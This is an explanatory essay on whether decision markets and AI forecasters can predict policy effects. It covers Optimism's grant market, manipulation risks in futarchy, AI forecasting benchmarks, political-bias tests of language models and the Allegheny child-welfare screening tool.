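In 2025 Optimism, a cryptocurrency organisation whose members vote on how to spend shared funds, used a decision market to allocate some of its grants. Optimism runs a family of linked networks called the Superchain, and at the time it wanted to increase *total value locked*, the value of deposits in applications on those networks.

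Optimism announced the rules beforehand. Forecasters would estimate how much the deposits of 23 candidate projects would grow if each received 100,000 of Optimism's OP tokens. The later analysis covers 22 projects. Forecasters bought "up" tokens if they thought the current estimate for a project was too low and "down" tokens if they thought it was too high. The five projects with the highest estimates would get the grants. Optimism's Grants Council, which normally awards the grants, would also pick five projects from the same list.

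Participants bet with play tokens, so they risked no real money. Newcomers received 50 tokens, and people with a history in Optimism's governance received more. The most successful forecasters could win real OP tokens, depending on how close their estimates were to the result and how much play money they had staked.

Play money attracted cheats as well as enthusiasts. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports that the organisers removed 4,122 suspected bots, which left 430 forecasters who made 5,898 trades. Almost nine in ten had never taken part in Optimism's governance before. The market and the council agreed on two of their five choices:

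| Project | Market's rank | Forecast growth in deposits | Council's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket Pool | 1 | $59 million | 2 |
| SuperForm | 2 | $48 million | 3 |
| Balancer & Beets | 3 | $47 million | 6 |
| Avantis | 4 | $44 million | Below 10 |
| Polynomial | 5 | $41.2 million | Below 10 |
| Silo | 6 | $41.2 million | 8 |
| Extra Finance | 7 | $39.7 million | 1 |
| Reservoir | 8 | $38.8 million | 5 |
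| Gyroscope | 10 | $37.4 million | 4 |

The market's forecasts were far too high. It predicted that its five winners would gain about $239 million between 20 March and 12 June, but one participant calculated that they gained about $31 million. The favourite, Rocket Pool, ended with no Superchain deposits, apparently because people had confused deposits in Rocket Pool itself with the use of its token elsewhere.

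The forecasts were too high by roughly $40 million a project on average, while less than $4 million separated fifth place from tenth. The ranking would still be correct if every forecast were too high by the same amount, but with gaps this small, even modest differences in error between projects could change the order. The organisers blame the overestimates on the lack of any penalty for wild guesses, and suspect that some people were trying to win grants for projects they liked.

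The market's five projects gained about $32.5 million more than the council's original five, though the two lists differed by only three projects. Most of the difference came from Balancer & Beets, which the council had ranked sixth, one point short of its top five. One more point for that project could have removed most of the market's advantage. The market's picks included the two projects that grew most and the one that did worst.

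One participant, speaking for members of the council, called the council a poor control group, writing that members had received little more than names on a spreadsheet and had left some votes blank. The organisers replied that the council had been free to run its usual application process. The same participant suggested comparing the market with a random draw, which would have been a good idea and cost very little.

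### Whether the grants caused the growth

Forecasters in the contest predicted how much each project would grow with a grant, but Optimism presumably wanted to know how much growth a grant would add. Suppose one project would gain $50 million without a grant and $51 million with one, and another would gain $5 million without and $15 million with. Even with perfect forecasts, the grant would go to the first project, where it would add $1 million, rather than the second, where it would add $10 million.

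A follow-up, Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis*, tried to measure the grants' effect. The analysts compared projects on either side of the cut-off between fifth and sixth place, where the forecasts were almost identical but only the fifth-placed project won a grant from the market. If projects on either side are otherwise similar, a jump in growth at the cut-off should come from the grant. Deposits appeared to rise more in the funded projects, but once the analysts adjusted for how fast each project had been growing since December 2024, the effect was still positive but no longer statistically significant.

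The analysis suggests that the forecasters partly picked projects that were already growing. That takes some forecasting skill, but a grant-maker could get much of the same benefit by looking at the previous winter's deposits. The analysis doesn't show that the grants were useless. It had 8,514 daily observations, but it compared only five funded projects with 17 others, some of which had grants from the council, including Silo, which was just below the funding cutoff.

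Before trading began, a participant called joanbp raised another problem in *Futarchy experiment*, worrying that forecasters would back whichever projects were easiest to hype and then try to make their own predictions come true. An organiser answered that other traders could profit by correcting inflated forecasts, and that rewards depended on actual deposits after three months. But if the hype attracted real deposits, the forecasts would prove correct and the forecasters would still earn those rewards. The organiser conceded that the choice of measure raised the same concern. It is unknown whether anyone hyped a project.

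### The Gnosis advisory pilot

Gnosis, another cryptocurrency organisation, chose a more cautious version. In February 2026 its members voted almost unanimously for a nine-month pilot in which market prices would appear beside each proposal and voters could ignore them. In *GIP-145*, the proposal that set up the pilot, kas.eth (2026) asked for $100,000 to start the markets, to be returned afterwards. Traders bet on what the price of Gnosis's token would be if a proposal passed and if it failed. If the two prices, averaged over five days, differed by more than 1 per cent, the display could include a voting recommendation. Hanson is chief scientist at the company running the pilot.

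The company promised a full report near the end of the pilot, and said it would judge success partly by whether voters found the prices useful and whether each market attracted more than ten users. It would also compare the conditional prices with the token's actual price a day after each decision. This comparison tests the forecast for the option voters chose, but not the proposal's causal effect. A token's price can easily move by more than 1 per cent in a day for unrelated reasons.

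### How proposers can distort the prices

The stakes in both trials were low. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, an analysis posted in August 2026, considers what could happen when a market controls a large treasury and anyone may request money from it. In its examples, a proposal passes if the organisation's token trades at least 2 per cent higher in the market that assumes approval than in the market that assumes rejection. The figures are invented, but the reasoning assumes only ordinary self-interest.

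Suppose a contractor asks for $300,000 to do work that will cost her $180,000. She keeps the approval price at $1.02 by buying every token that doubters offer. If she never does the work, those tokens are worth only 99 cents, so she loses 3 cents on each. If doubters sell her 4 million tokens, she loses $120,000, which is cheaper than doing the work, so she takes the $300,000 and does nothing. If they sell her 10 million, doing nothing would lose her $300,000, so she does the work and the tokens are worth what she paid. The organisation therefore gets the work only if doubters sell her enough tokens that her loss from doing nothing would exceed the cost of the work.

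A consultant who wants $1 million for useless advice can do something similar. If the advice would reduce the token's value to 98 cents, holding the price at $1.02 costs him 4 cents for each token he buys, so he still profits unless holders sell him at least 25 million. Many won't sell, because they like the token even with a slightly worse treasury. He loses money on his trades, as Hanson would expect, but his fee is larger than the loss.

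Vagueness can also protect a bad proposal. Suppose a plan has secret terms, and a sceptical trader thinks the plan is 60 per cent likely to be worthless. Betting against it would earn her $26,000 if she is right and lose her $60,000 if the terms turn out to be excellent. On average she would lose $8,400, so she does not bet, although she thinks the plan is probably bad.

A proposer can also exploit the bias seen in the coin experiment by submitting a campaign just before a crucial detail becomes known. The approval price then mostly reflects the cases in which the news is good.

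The crudest way to exploit a decision market is to make a threat. A company asks for a $500,000 renewal of a service worth $100,000 and promises to cause trouble if it is refused. The price if the renewal is rejected falls to 96.5 cents, below the 99 cents if it is approved, so the overpriced renewal passes. The traders are right that paying is better than suffering the damage. An organisation that always refused such demands might receive fewer of them, but a market that only compares two prices at a time can't commit the organisation to refusing.

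In the replies, one reader doubts that this would happen much in practice. If a market approved an obvious rip-off, holders would expect more to follow and mark the token down by 5 or 10 per cent instead of 1 or 2, so the proposer would have to buy far more tokens. The analysis's author agrees that this could help, but points out that it relies on the same selection effect that distorts decision markets elsewhere, so correcting the distortion would weaken the protection. Some holders would also keep their tokens even at the lower valuation.

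Some defences work within the market, such as letting people who own no tokens bet against a proposal, or sometimes choosing at random. The others need reviewers to reject vague proposals, threats, and contracts that let the proposer avoid the work. Those reviewers could approve their own bad proposals and block everyone else's, so somebody would have to supervise them.

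## Testing how well AI forecasts policy effects

Researchers have tested AI forecasters far more thoroughly than decision markets, but mostly on questions about events, such as who will win an election. A government choosing a policy needs to know what the policy would change. Skill at finding and weighing evidence about events should help predict that too, but tests of conditional questions come closer to this task. The closest so far is a study that had language models predict the results of policy trials.

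### Forecasting events

The best-known test is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Such a test must prevent *leakage*, which happens when the forecaster already has access to the answer. For example, a model asked today about the 2024 American election may have the result in its training data. The research group Epoch AI explains that ForecastBench avoids this by using questions about events that have not happened yet.

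Half the questions in each round are *dataset questions*, which a program generates from public statistics on subjects such as share prices, interest rates and armed conflict. The other half are *market questions*, taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The institute considers market questions a better test of human-like skill because they often concern one-off events, whereas dataset questions favour computers, which have a natural advantage at looking up long series of figures.

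In October 2025, superforecasters still had a modest lead over the best language model, according to *How well can large language models predict the future?* by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger. By July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reads their reasoning and produces the final forecast. On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters, which no AI had done before.

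These "statistically indistinguishable" results are compatible with equal skill, but also with a small lead for the superforecasters. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would still produce a gap at least as large as the measured one about 41 per cent of the time. For Google DeepMind's system, the figure is 14 per cent.

The institute also has no human forecasts from after 2024, so it has to estimate how the same people would have done on newer questions. It warns that this estimate becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, although research shows that they do better in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasting, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the institute concedes the company's main point about the age of the comparison. The institute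 planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026 and had published no results from it by early December.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question in a contest run by the forecasting site Metaculus. That lead is far too small to distinguish from luck, and it is down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

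People and bots also compete in the Metaculus Cup. Astral Codex Ten reported that humans took the first two places in spring 2026 and an AI from the company Preseen came third. On 20 August, with the summer Cup still running, a bot was first and AI held five of the top ten places, according to de Neufville (2026) in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. He works with Preseen but warns against reading too much into these standings, which he compares to exhibition matches. The autumn Cup runs until 1 January 2027, according to Metaculus.

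### How much the market price helps

On ForecastBench's market questions, both humans and AI systems can see a recent market price before they answer. A forecaster could therefore do fairly well by copying it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated how well, using the benchmark's own scale, on which higher is better:

| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| Always answers 50 per cent | 50 |
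| ForecastBench's basic models, without the price | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's basic models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Dominus tested 527 entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than the price. With so many entries, a few would beat the price by luck, and once the analysis allowed for this, none did demonstrably better. The superforecasters and Cassi's system came closest, and each would have counted as demonstrably better if it had been the only entry tested.

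Most questions a ministry asks have no prediction market, and without a market price the basic models did little better than answering 50 per cent to everything. Those models lack the search tools that Cassi's system uses, so the best systems might lose much less accuracy without a price, but there is no similar comparison for them.

Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system forecast decisions by the US Federal Reserve. The system only matched the market, and its written reasoning for one meeting showed that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers", which a finance ministry could have read itself.

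### Conditional questions and a strategy game

In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI models on conditional questions, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. According to Alexander, who spoke to forecasting experts at the institute a year later, the models seemed not to fully understand what a condition was. The experts expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still worse at these questions than top superforecasters. They wouldn't guess how it compared with an average intelligent person. At least three companies already offer conditional forecasts to customers.

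The institute is testing such questions by replaying Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization* in which players build rival empires.

Replaying a saved game lets researchers measure the effect of a decision. In an invented example, they save a game at turn 60 and let computer players finish it 100 times. Rome attacks a neighbour in 40 of those games and ends with an average of 900 gold. In the other 60 it stays at peace and ends with an average of 600. The researchers then reload the save, force Rome to attack in 100 new games, and forbid it to attack in another 100. Rome now averages 650 gold with an attack and 750 without. Attacks looked profitable in the first set of games because Rome mostly attacked when it was already doing well. A forecaster that distinguishes correlation from causation should expect 300 more gold if it learns that Rome attacked than if it learns that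 Rome stayed at peace, but should advise Rome that attacking would reduce its final gold by 100 on average.

*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) contains the Freeciv results published so far. These concern ordinary forecasts, such as whether Rome's treasury will be larger at turn 180 than at turn 60. The institute's researchers expect to have a better measure of conditional forecasting within a few months. Alexander sees no obvious reason why the gap between ordinary and causal forecasting should differ between the game and the real world. But it might, because Freeciv's computer players follow fixed rules, while much of the difficulty in forecasting a real policy's effects is guessing how people will respond to it.

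### Forecasting the results of policy trials

Randomised trials show a policy's causal effect by comparing people who received it with similar people who did not. Economists often register a detailed plan before running a trial. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave language models these plans and asked them to predict the results.

She looked for studies whose findings first became public in 2026 and found 39 suitable ones, on subjects including AI tutoring, help for job seekers, savings in Kenya and bans on phones in schools. One AI model wrote questions from the studies' plans and another reviewed them, and neither saw the finished papers. This produced 14,103 questions, most of which had no clear numerical answer in the papers. After further checks that each question matched a published result, 1,459 questions from 36 papers remained.

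Six models then answered without web access. In a typical question, they had to predict by how many percentage points a shop's new pricing would change the share of visitors who bought something. The trials measured very different things, so Vivalt converted every effect into *standard deviations*, a measure of how widely an outcome varies between people.

The newest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could be fairly tested on only the 862 questions from 21 papers released since May. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations. Guessing the average effect in the other papers would have given a median error of 0.082.

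If the standard deviation of yearly incomes is $1,000, Astra's median error is $53, and the error from guessing the average is $82. Astra's mean error is $98. Suppose a ministry receives forecasts that a training scheme will raise incomes by $130 and a wage subsidy will raise them by $100. The $30 gap is smaller than the typical error in either forecast, so it should not determine which policy the ministry chooses. The ranking could still be right if both forecasts were too high by a similar amount, but the ministry cannot know that in advance. A gap of $300 would be much better evidence that one policy raises incomes more than the other.

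Astra's errors look small partly because the effects were small. Its mean squared error, which gives large misses more weight, was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect, a reduction of just under half. Of the older models tested on the same questions, four did nearly as well, at about 0.023, and only GPT-5.1 was clearly behind, at 0.030.

Some of the remaining error came from the trials, because a trial of a few hundred people only estimates the true effect. Even a perfect forecast of that effect would differ slightly from the published figure. Vivalt could correct for this on 538 of the questions, which reduced Astra's squared error from 0.024 to 0.015.

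The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. Vivalt asked each model for a range with an 80 per cent chance of containing the result. For five of the six models, the ranges contained the result between 75 and 83 per cent of the time, and errors tended to be larger when the ranges were wider. A government could use the widths of the ranges to decide which policies most need a trial.

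Vivalt compared the models with simple rules and not with people, so these results don't show that AI forecasts trials better than experts do. Her strongest comparison used older studies of 47 combinations of a policy and an outcome, such as cash grants and school enrolment. Predicting each study from all the others of the same kind gave a squared error of 0.095, more than four times Astra's. But effects were larger in the older studies, and when Vivalt rescaled them to match, the error fell to 0.035 and its difference from Astra's was no longer statistically significant.

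### Whether the models had seen the answers

A model could look far more skilful than it is if its training data included the results it was asked to predict. Vivalt therefore tested each model only on papers released after the training cut-off stated by its developer. Because researchers often discuss findings before they publish a paper, she also searched seminar abstracts, slides and news reports for earlier disclosures, and dropped a whole paper if any of its results might already have been public.

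She also asked the models to report any result they remembered. None did so for the 39 papers, but some did for papers she had excluded, which suggests the question can catch real leaks. Leaked papers should be among the best predicted, so she also removed up to half of the papers, starting with those each model had forecast most accurately. The models still beat the average of the remaining papers.

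The plans could also have contained hints, because some included results from small pilot studies. One plan, for a study of racial discrimination in nursing home admissions, listed gaps of 15, 11 and 20 percentage points from its pilot. Only three of the 21 papers had pilot findings, but leaving them out removed 611 of Astra's 862 questions. On the remaining questions, Astra's squared error was slightly higher, at 0.023, compared with 0.038 for guessing the average, so the pilots do not explain its success.

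These checks make large leaks unlikely, but they can't rule out that a model learned something from a private conversation that later reached the web, or that researchers revised a plan after seeing early results.

### From trials to national reforms

Of the 39 studies, 37 were randomised, which makes their results trustworthy. But most national reforms differ from trials in ways that affect the outcome, so a model could predict a trial perfectly and still give a minister a misleading forecast of the reform. If a trial coaches 1,000 job seekers, some of them may get jobs that other applicants would otherwise have had, and these count as successes in the trial. If a government coached every job seeker in the country, many would be competing with one another, and the effect on total employment could be much smaller. A large reform can also change prices and wages, and ordinary offices have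 to deliver it without a research team watching.

The questions that passed Vivalt's screening may also have been unusually easy. They came from researchers who had written detailed plans, and studies with longer plans tended to be easier to predict. A minister's one-page proposal gives a forecaster less information. Vivalt argues for using the forecasts anyway because governments often have to decide without a trial, so an AI forecast only has to be better than the guess officials would otherwise make.

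Some policy forecasting tools have passed much easier tests. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Anticipate Behavioral Responses to Social Policies?*, trained a model to predict which Chinese workers without regular employment join a pension scheme. It scored 0.93 out of 1 on new cases from the survey used in its training, and an average of 0.75 on four other surveys. But the model was told whether each worker had belonged to a scheme before, which helps to predict who belongs now but is little help in predicting who would join if the government halved contributions. Testing predictions of that kind would require data from before and after a change in the rules.

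### Growth that suddenly stops

A forecaster that usually does well may fail in the emergencies when a government most wants its advice. Merrill and colleagues tested about thirty language models on figures that grow faster and faster and then may abruptly turn, such as infections in an epidemic. They found that the more capable models made worse forecasts over long periods.

The table shows the correlation between models' general capability and their accuracy on long-range forecasts. A correlation of 1 would mean that more capable models always did better, and −1 would mean that they always did worse.

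| What the models forecast | Correlation between capability and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Simulated epidemics | −0.62 |
| Simulated steady growth, followed by a fall | +0.61 |
| Covid cases in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 American cities from 2006 | −0.67 |
| Prices during 12 hyperinflations | −0.59 |
| Measles in American states, 1928 to 1962 | −0.41 |

For measles, the more capable models forecast better than the less capable ones at two weeks ahead but worse by 20 weeks. This result is the most convincing because Merrill and colleagues used every season with adequate data instead of picking cases in which growth had collapsed. Influenza, which grew less explosively, did not show the pattern.

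The errors came mainly from the highest estimates, which more capable models raised when they detected that growth was accelerating. In a forecast about Brazil's hyperinflation of the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could stabilise prices but still followed the trend, and its middle estimate was about seven million times too high.

Such errors can go unnoticed when forecasts are scored only on yes-or-no questions. Suppose two models each give a 90 per cent chance that weekly infections will pass 1,000, and the actual number is 2,000. Both get a Brier score of 0.01. But one model also gave a 10 per cent chance of more than 5,000 infections, while the other gave the same chance of more than 500,000. A health ministry that prepared for the second model's upper estimate would order a hundred times as many beds as one that prepared for the first's. Merrill and colleagues used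 a score that in effect adds up the Brier score at every threshold, which would penalise the second model heavily.

In these tests the models saw only unlabelled numbers. When the prompt named the country and labelled the figures as Covid cases, the more capable models did better again. Labels also helped with house prices and measles, but they made no difference with hyperinflation, even though the models could usually identify the crisis when asked. Context therefore reduces the risk in some subjects but does not remove it. In the simulated epidemics a public-health measure ended the growth, so a model with this weakness might underestimate the effect of the kind of policy it was supposed to assess.

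Alexander writes that leading human and AI forecasters have made the opposite error about AI itself, underestimating its progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it solved one in September. Some of the experts he consulted doubt that forecasting AI progress poses a special problem, but a government shouldn't assume that an AI forecaster always exaggerates growth.

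### Rule changes on a Chinese social network

*No Note Is an Island* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) directly compared AI and human forecasts about Weibo, a Chinese social network where users can attach corrections to misleading posts. It examined five changes to the rules for these notes, one of which began paying users for notes that the company approved. For each change, models and human forecasters predicted whether four measures of activity would rise, fall or stay within 20 per cent of their expected level, both in the first two weeks and in roughly the second and third months. This made 40 questions.

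GPT-6 Astra got 66.7 per cent right. Twelve people who knew the system averaged 50 per cent, and the other three models scored between 39 and 53 per cent. Always answering "rise" would have scored 40 per cent, because 16 of the 40 measures rose.

This is weaker evidence than Vivalt's. The 40 answers depend on only five rule changes, so a forecaster who understood one change well could get eight answers right, a fifth of the total. The expected levels came from a statistical projection of earlier activity, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that other events at the same time could have affected the results. The last rule change was in October 2025, six months before Astra's training cut-off, so its training data may include reports of what followed. The human figure is an average of individual scores, but combining twelve people's answers might have produced a better forecast than most of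 them made alone.

Models could also predict the direction of a change without being able to predict its course. When Fan and colleagues used the models to set up a simulation of daily activity, the simulated days bore little relation to the real ones, with correlations from −0.10 to 0.16. Such forecasts might be good enough for choosing between two rules, but a manager could not use them to decide how many reviewers to employ each week.

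### A test before relying on a forecaster

No published test covers the forecasts that a particular government would ask for, but a government could run its own test. Unlike outside researchers, it may have unpublished results from finished pilots. If nobody has discussed those results in public, no model can have learned them, and the government can score the forecasts immediately instead of waiting years.

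1. A research office with no stake in the forecaster chooses the studies. It includes disappointing pilots, and some larger reforms that reached different regions at different times.
2. It writes a question for each main outcome, stating the policy, the alternative, the people affected and the date. The forecaster receives the plan, with any pilot findings removed and no market price.
3. The forecaster estimates each effect and gives a range. The department's own economists answer the same questions, and the office also records a simple guess based on past policies of the same kind.
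4. The office locks the answers away. For pilots still under way, this stops the people running them from acting on a forecast and changing the result.
5. It scores the whole range and not only a yes-or-no answer. It looks separately at fast-growing figures and at large reforms, and checks whether the errors favour one side of politics.

The office should count studies rather than questions, because forecasts on thirty questions about one pilot tend to be right or wrong together. If the AI is closer than the economists in 13 studies out of 20, that could easily be luck. If both were equally good, the AI would still win at least 13 about 13 per cent of the time. The chance of it winning at least 39 out of 60, the same success rate, is only about 1 per cent. A small government might need to pool its pilots with those of other governments to get that many studies.

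The pass mark should depend on the decisions that the forecasts will inform, and the office should set it before anyone sees the scores. If a ministry usually chooses between schemes whose effects on income differ by about $100, the office can pair past schemes that differed by that much and count how often the forecaster correctly predicted which one raised income more. A forecaster that was right in 55 per cent of pairs would be little better than a coin toss, even if its average error was small.

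Developers replace their models every few months, and a new version could do worse on some subjects even if it is better overall. The office should therefore keep some pilot results unpublished to test new versions, because published results may be in later models' training data.

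## Finding value judgements inside the forecasts

A forecaster can pass every accuracy test and still have made choices that belonged to the public. Some critics of futarchy think this is hard to avoid. The economist Tyler Cowen wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Where do I disagree with Robin Hanson?* (2007) that he would bet against futarchy and doesn't think "values and beliefs can be so easily separated". He also thought that democracy, besides finding good policies, lets people express themselves and helps hold a country together. Hanson replied on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that he agreed about these other functions and had "never said fact-value separation was easy".

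Cowen's remark could mean that people believe whatever suits their values, that forecasting requires value choices even from somebody with no politics, or that forecasters' political leanings distort their answers. A government would need a different remedy for each problem.

### Beliefs that follow values

Hanson himself has argued that facts do little to change people's views on policy. According to a post on Econlib (2007), he reads the research as showing that once you know somebody's core values, their beliefs about how the world works don't help you predict which policies they favour. If so, two groups of voters with the same values would support rent control about equally often, even if only one group expected it to cause shortages. The post suggests that facts may still matter by changing people's values. For example, students who believe that nobody should put a price on human life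 may give up that belief after studying health economics.

Value judgements hidden in forecasts are a bigger problem for advice that voters are free to ignore than for betting markets. Traders who let their politics guide their bets on rents should lose money to traders who don't, and an AI trained to score well on forecasting questions is under similar pressure. But neither markets nor AI can help if the public sets a goal and then changes its values after seeing the forecasts. A government could allow for this by showing people the forecasts and letting them openly revise how much weight they give to different outcomes before it decides.

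### How sure is sure enough

Even a forecaster with no political views may have to make value choices. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, people should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. Philosophers call this the argument from *inductive risk*, which is the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one.

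Suppose a regulator must decide whether to approve a new water treatment that might leave a toxic residue. If approving a toxic treatment would be 99 times as bad as refusing a safe one, the regulator should approve only if the chance of toxicity is below 1 per cent. If it would be only four times as bad, the limit rises to 20 per cent. A scientist who reports only that the treatment is safe has chosen a limit on the regulator's behalf.

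The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists can report a probability instead of accepting or rejecting a claim, and leave the decision to whoever has to act. If the scientist says there is a 5 per cent chance of toxicity, a regulator with the 1 per cent limit will refuse the treatment and one with the 20 per cent limit will approve it. Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports 5 per cent has still accepted the claim that 5 per cent is the right figure.

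Jeffrey's answer suits an AI forecaster better than it suits most scientists, because the AI can give a probability for every question and never has to announce a verdict. Rudner's objection still has some force, since someone decides how much searching and computing to pay for before the AI answers, and might reasonably pay more when the question is about poison. That choice affects the forecast's quality but doesn't commit the regulator to any particular limit. The larger danger is that officials read only the summary, because an AI that writes "the treatment is safe" there has chosen a limit for them.

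Another philosopher, Heather Douglas, argued in 2000 that value choices come in earlier, when researchers select their data, categories and methods. In one of her cases, research on whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, pathologists who looked at the same liver slides disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Suppose that 4 of 50 exposed rats have clear tumours and another 6 have doubtful ones. The tumour rate is 8 per cent without the doubtful cases and 20 per cent with them. A researcher has a reason to count the doubtful cases if they most fear missing a poison, and to leave them out if they most fear banning a useful chemical.

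Reporting probabilities does not solve this problem, because an AI that reads the published study sees only the 8 or the 20, not the slides. It may also learn from papers whose authors wrote that a chemical had "no effect" when they meant only that their evidence fell short of a conventional cut-off. Its developers make further choices, such as which subjects to include in its training questions.

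Testing can settle some of these choices without appealing to values. If one method of counting tumours leads to worse forecasts of human illness, everyone has a reason to drop it. But testing can't show whether to forecast cancers alone or all illnesses, since the AI could be equally accurate about both. Douglas is therefore right that a probability can contain value choices. An AI makes them easier to examine because, if someone knows to ask, it can redo a forecast with and without the doubtful cases in a few minutes.

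### Testing language models for political leanings

A forecaster that favours one side of politics should make more mistakes in that side's favour than against it. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, looked for this pattern in 20 language models. They used 10,490 causal findings from leading economics and finance journals. For each one, the models read a description of the setting and predicted whether the effect was positive, negative, mixed or not statistically significant.

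On 1,056 of these questions, supporters of free markets and supporters of government intervention would expect different answers. For example, market supporters tend to expect a higher minimum wage to reduce employment, while intervention supporters expect employment not to fall. The published result matched the intervention view on 507 questions and the market view on 371. It matched neither on the other 178, so the comparison leaves them out.

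| Models | Accuracy when the evidence favoured intervention | Accuracy when it favoured markets | Gap, from unrounded figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 closed models, which only their developers can run | 72.5% | 64.1% | 8.5 points |
| 7 open models, which anyone can download | 66.1% | 51.9% | 14.2 points |

Seventeen of the 20 models did better when the evidence favoured intervention. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash did slightly better when it did not, by 0.9, 3.3 and 0.4 points respectively. Across all the models, the gap was about 20 points on health care and only 1 point on trade.

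The questions on which the evidence favoured markets might have been harder, so Lee and colleagues matched 352 questions from each side by subject and difficulty. The average gap across all 20 models fell only from 10.5 points to 9.5. GPT-5-mini, one of the models being tested, had rated the difficulty, which weakens this check. Rewording the instructions also made little difference to the gap.

Language models also determined which questions counted as politically contested. Models from the GPT, Claude, Qwen and Grok families predicted what each side would expect, without being shown the published result, and the majority answer became the label. Two economics professors then checked 126 of the labels, and one accepted 94 per cent and the other 98 per cent. But they were judging answers the models had already given, and might have agreed less often if they had labelled the questions from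 scratch. If the models' answers rely on the same crude stereotype of free-market economists, some of the questions may reflect that stereotype instead of a real disagreement.

The gap could also arise without any political preference. The evidence favoured intervention on 57.7 per cent of the 878 questions. A forecaster who knew only this and guessed at random, choosing the intervention answer 57.7 per cent of the time, would be right on 57.7 per cent of the questions where the evidence favoured intervention and 42.3 per cent of the rest, a gap of 15.4 points. The models behaved a little like this forecaster. When they chose one side's answer, they chose the intervention answer 59.5 per cent of the time, close to the true share. Pairing the questions by difficulty would not remove this effect, because a model would still favour the intervention answer on the paired questions.

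The study shows that most of these models were less reliable when the evidence went against intervention, but it doesn't show why. A ministry that asked one of them hundreds of questions might get roughly the right number of answers favouring intervention and still be misled more often about the cases where intervention failed. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the journals may also be skewed, because economists choose which questions to study and editors choose which results to publish. A model that had learned this skew would look accurate in the test.

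In two Qwen models, the gap existed before the developer trained them to follow instructions and grew afterwards, in one case from 9.9 points to 20.3. This suggests that later training can make a leaning worse. The most recent models in the test tended to lean less towards intervention, and developers have released newer ones since. The models predicted only the direction of each effect, so the results don't show whether their probabilities would also be skewed.

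### The Allegheny child-welfare tool

The clearest example of value choices inside a government forecast comes from a much simpler kind of model, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has used it since 2016 to help staff decide which reports of possible child neglect to investigate. State law requires the county to investigate reports of abuse. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the tool estimates the probability that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years and converts that probability into a score from 1 to 20.

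If the score is 18 or higher and the household includes a child under 16, the software selects an investigation by default. If it is 12 or lower and every child is at least 7, the default is not to investigate. Supervisors can override either default, and the investigators never see the score.

Deciding what to predict was a value choice. The department's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm", but the model predicts removal from the home, a decision made by officials and a judge. A child can suffer harm that nobody notices, and officials can remove a child whose family mainly needed better housing. The first version of the tool also predicted whether somebody would report the family again. The county dropped that outcome because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect.

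In the ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), Gerchick and colleagues, working with the American Civil Liberties Union, examined a version that the county was using in 2021. They found value choices in several technical decisions:

| Design choice | Effect on families |
|---|---|
| Judge the household by its highest-scoring child | The tool would label 33 per cent of Black households high-risk, against 20 per cent of other households |
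| Count juvenile probation records | Somebody in the household has one in 27 per cent of reports about Black households and 9 per cent of others |
| Count use of public mental health and addiction services | This can add up to 3 points to a score, while families who pay for private care probably leave no record |
| Count whether anyone has ever been in the county jail | This affects 65 per cent of reports about Black households and 40 per cent of others, and a family can never clear the record |

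In the audit's example, a family has children aged 5, 10 and 15 with scores of 5, 10 and 18. The tool labels the whole family high-risk, even if the report is only about the youngest. Using the highest child's score for the whole family makes large families look more dangerous. Each score covers about 5 per cent of children, so roughly 15 per cent score 18 or higher. If siblings' scores were unrelated, a family with three children would have a 39 per cent chance of including at least one child who scores that high. Siblings probably have similar scores, so the real figure should be lower, but adding a child can never reduce a family's score. Family size does not fully explain the racial gap, because Black households had higher scores on average than other households of the same size.

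The probation, jail and mental health records added almost nothing to the tool's accuracy. The county's developers had measured accuracy by how often the model ranked a child who was later removed from home above one who was not. The original model scored 0.739, and when the ACLU researchers retrained it without the juvenile probation records, it scored 0.737. The result was the same without the records of whether anyone had "ever" been in jail, on juvenile probation or eligible for benefits. Leaving out all these records and the mental health data lowered the score by less than 0.01. The developers could therefore have chosen among several models that were about equally accurate but would have led to investigations of different families.

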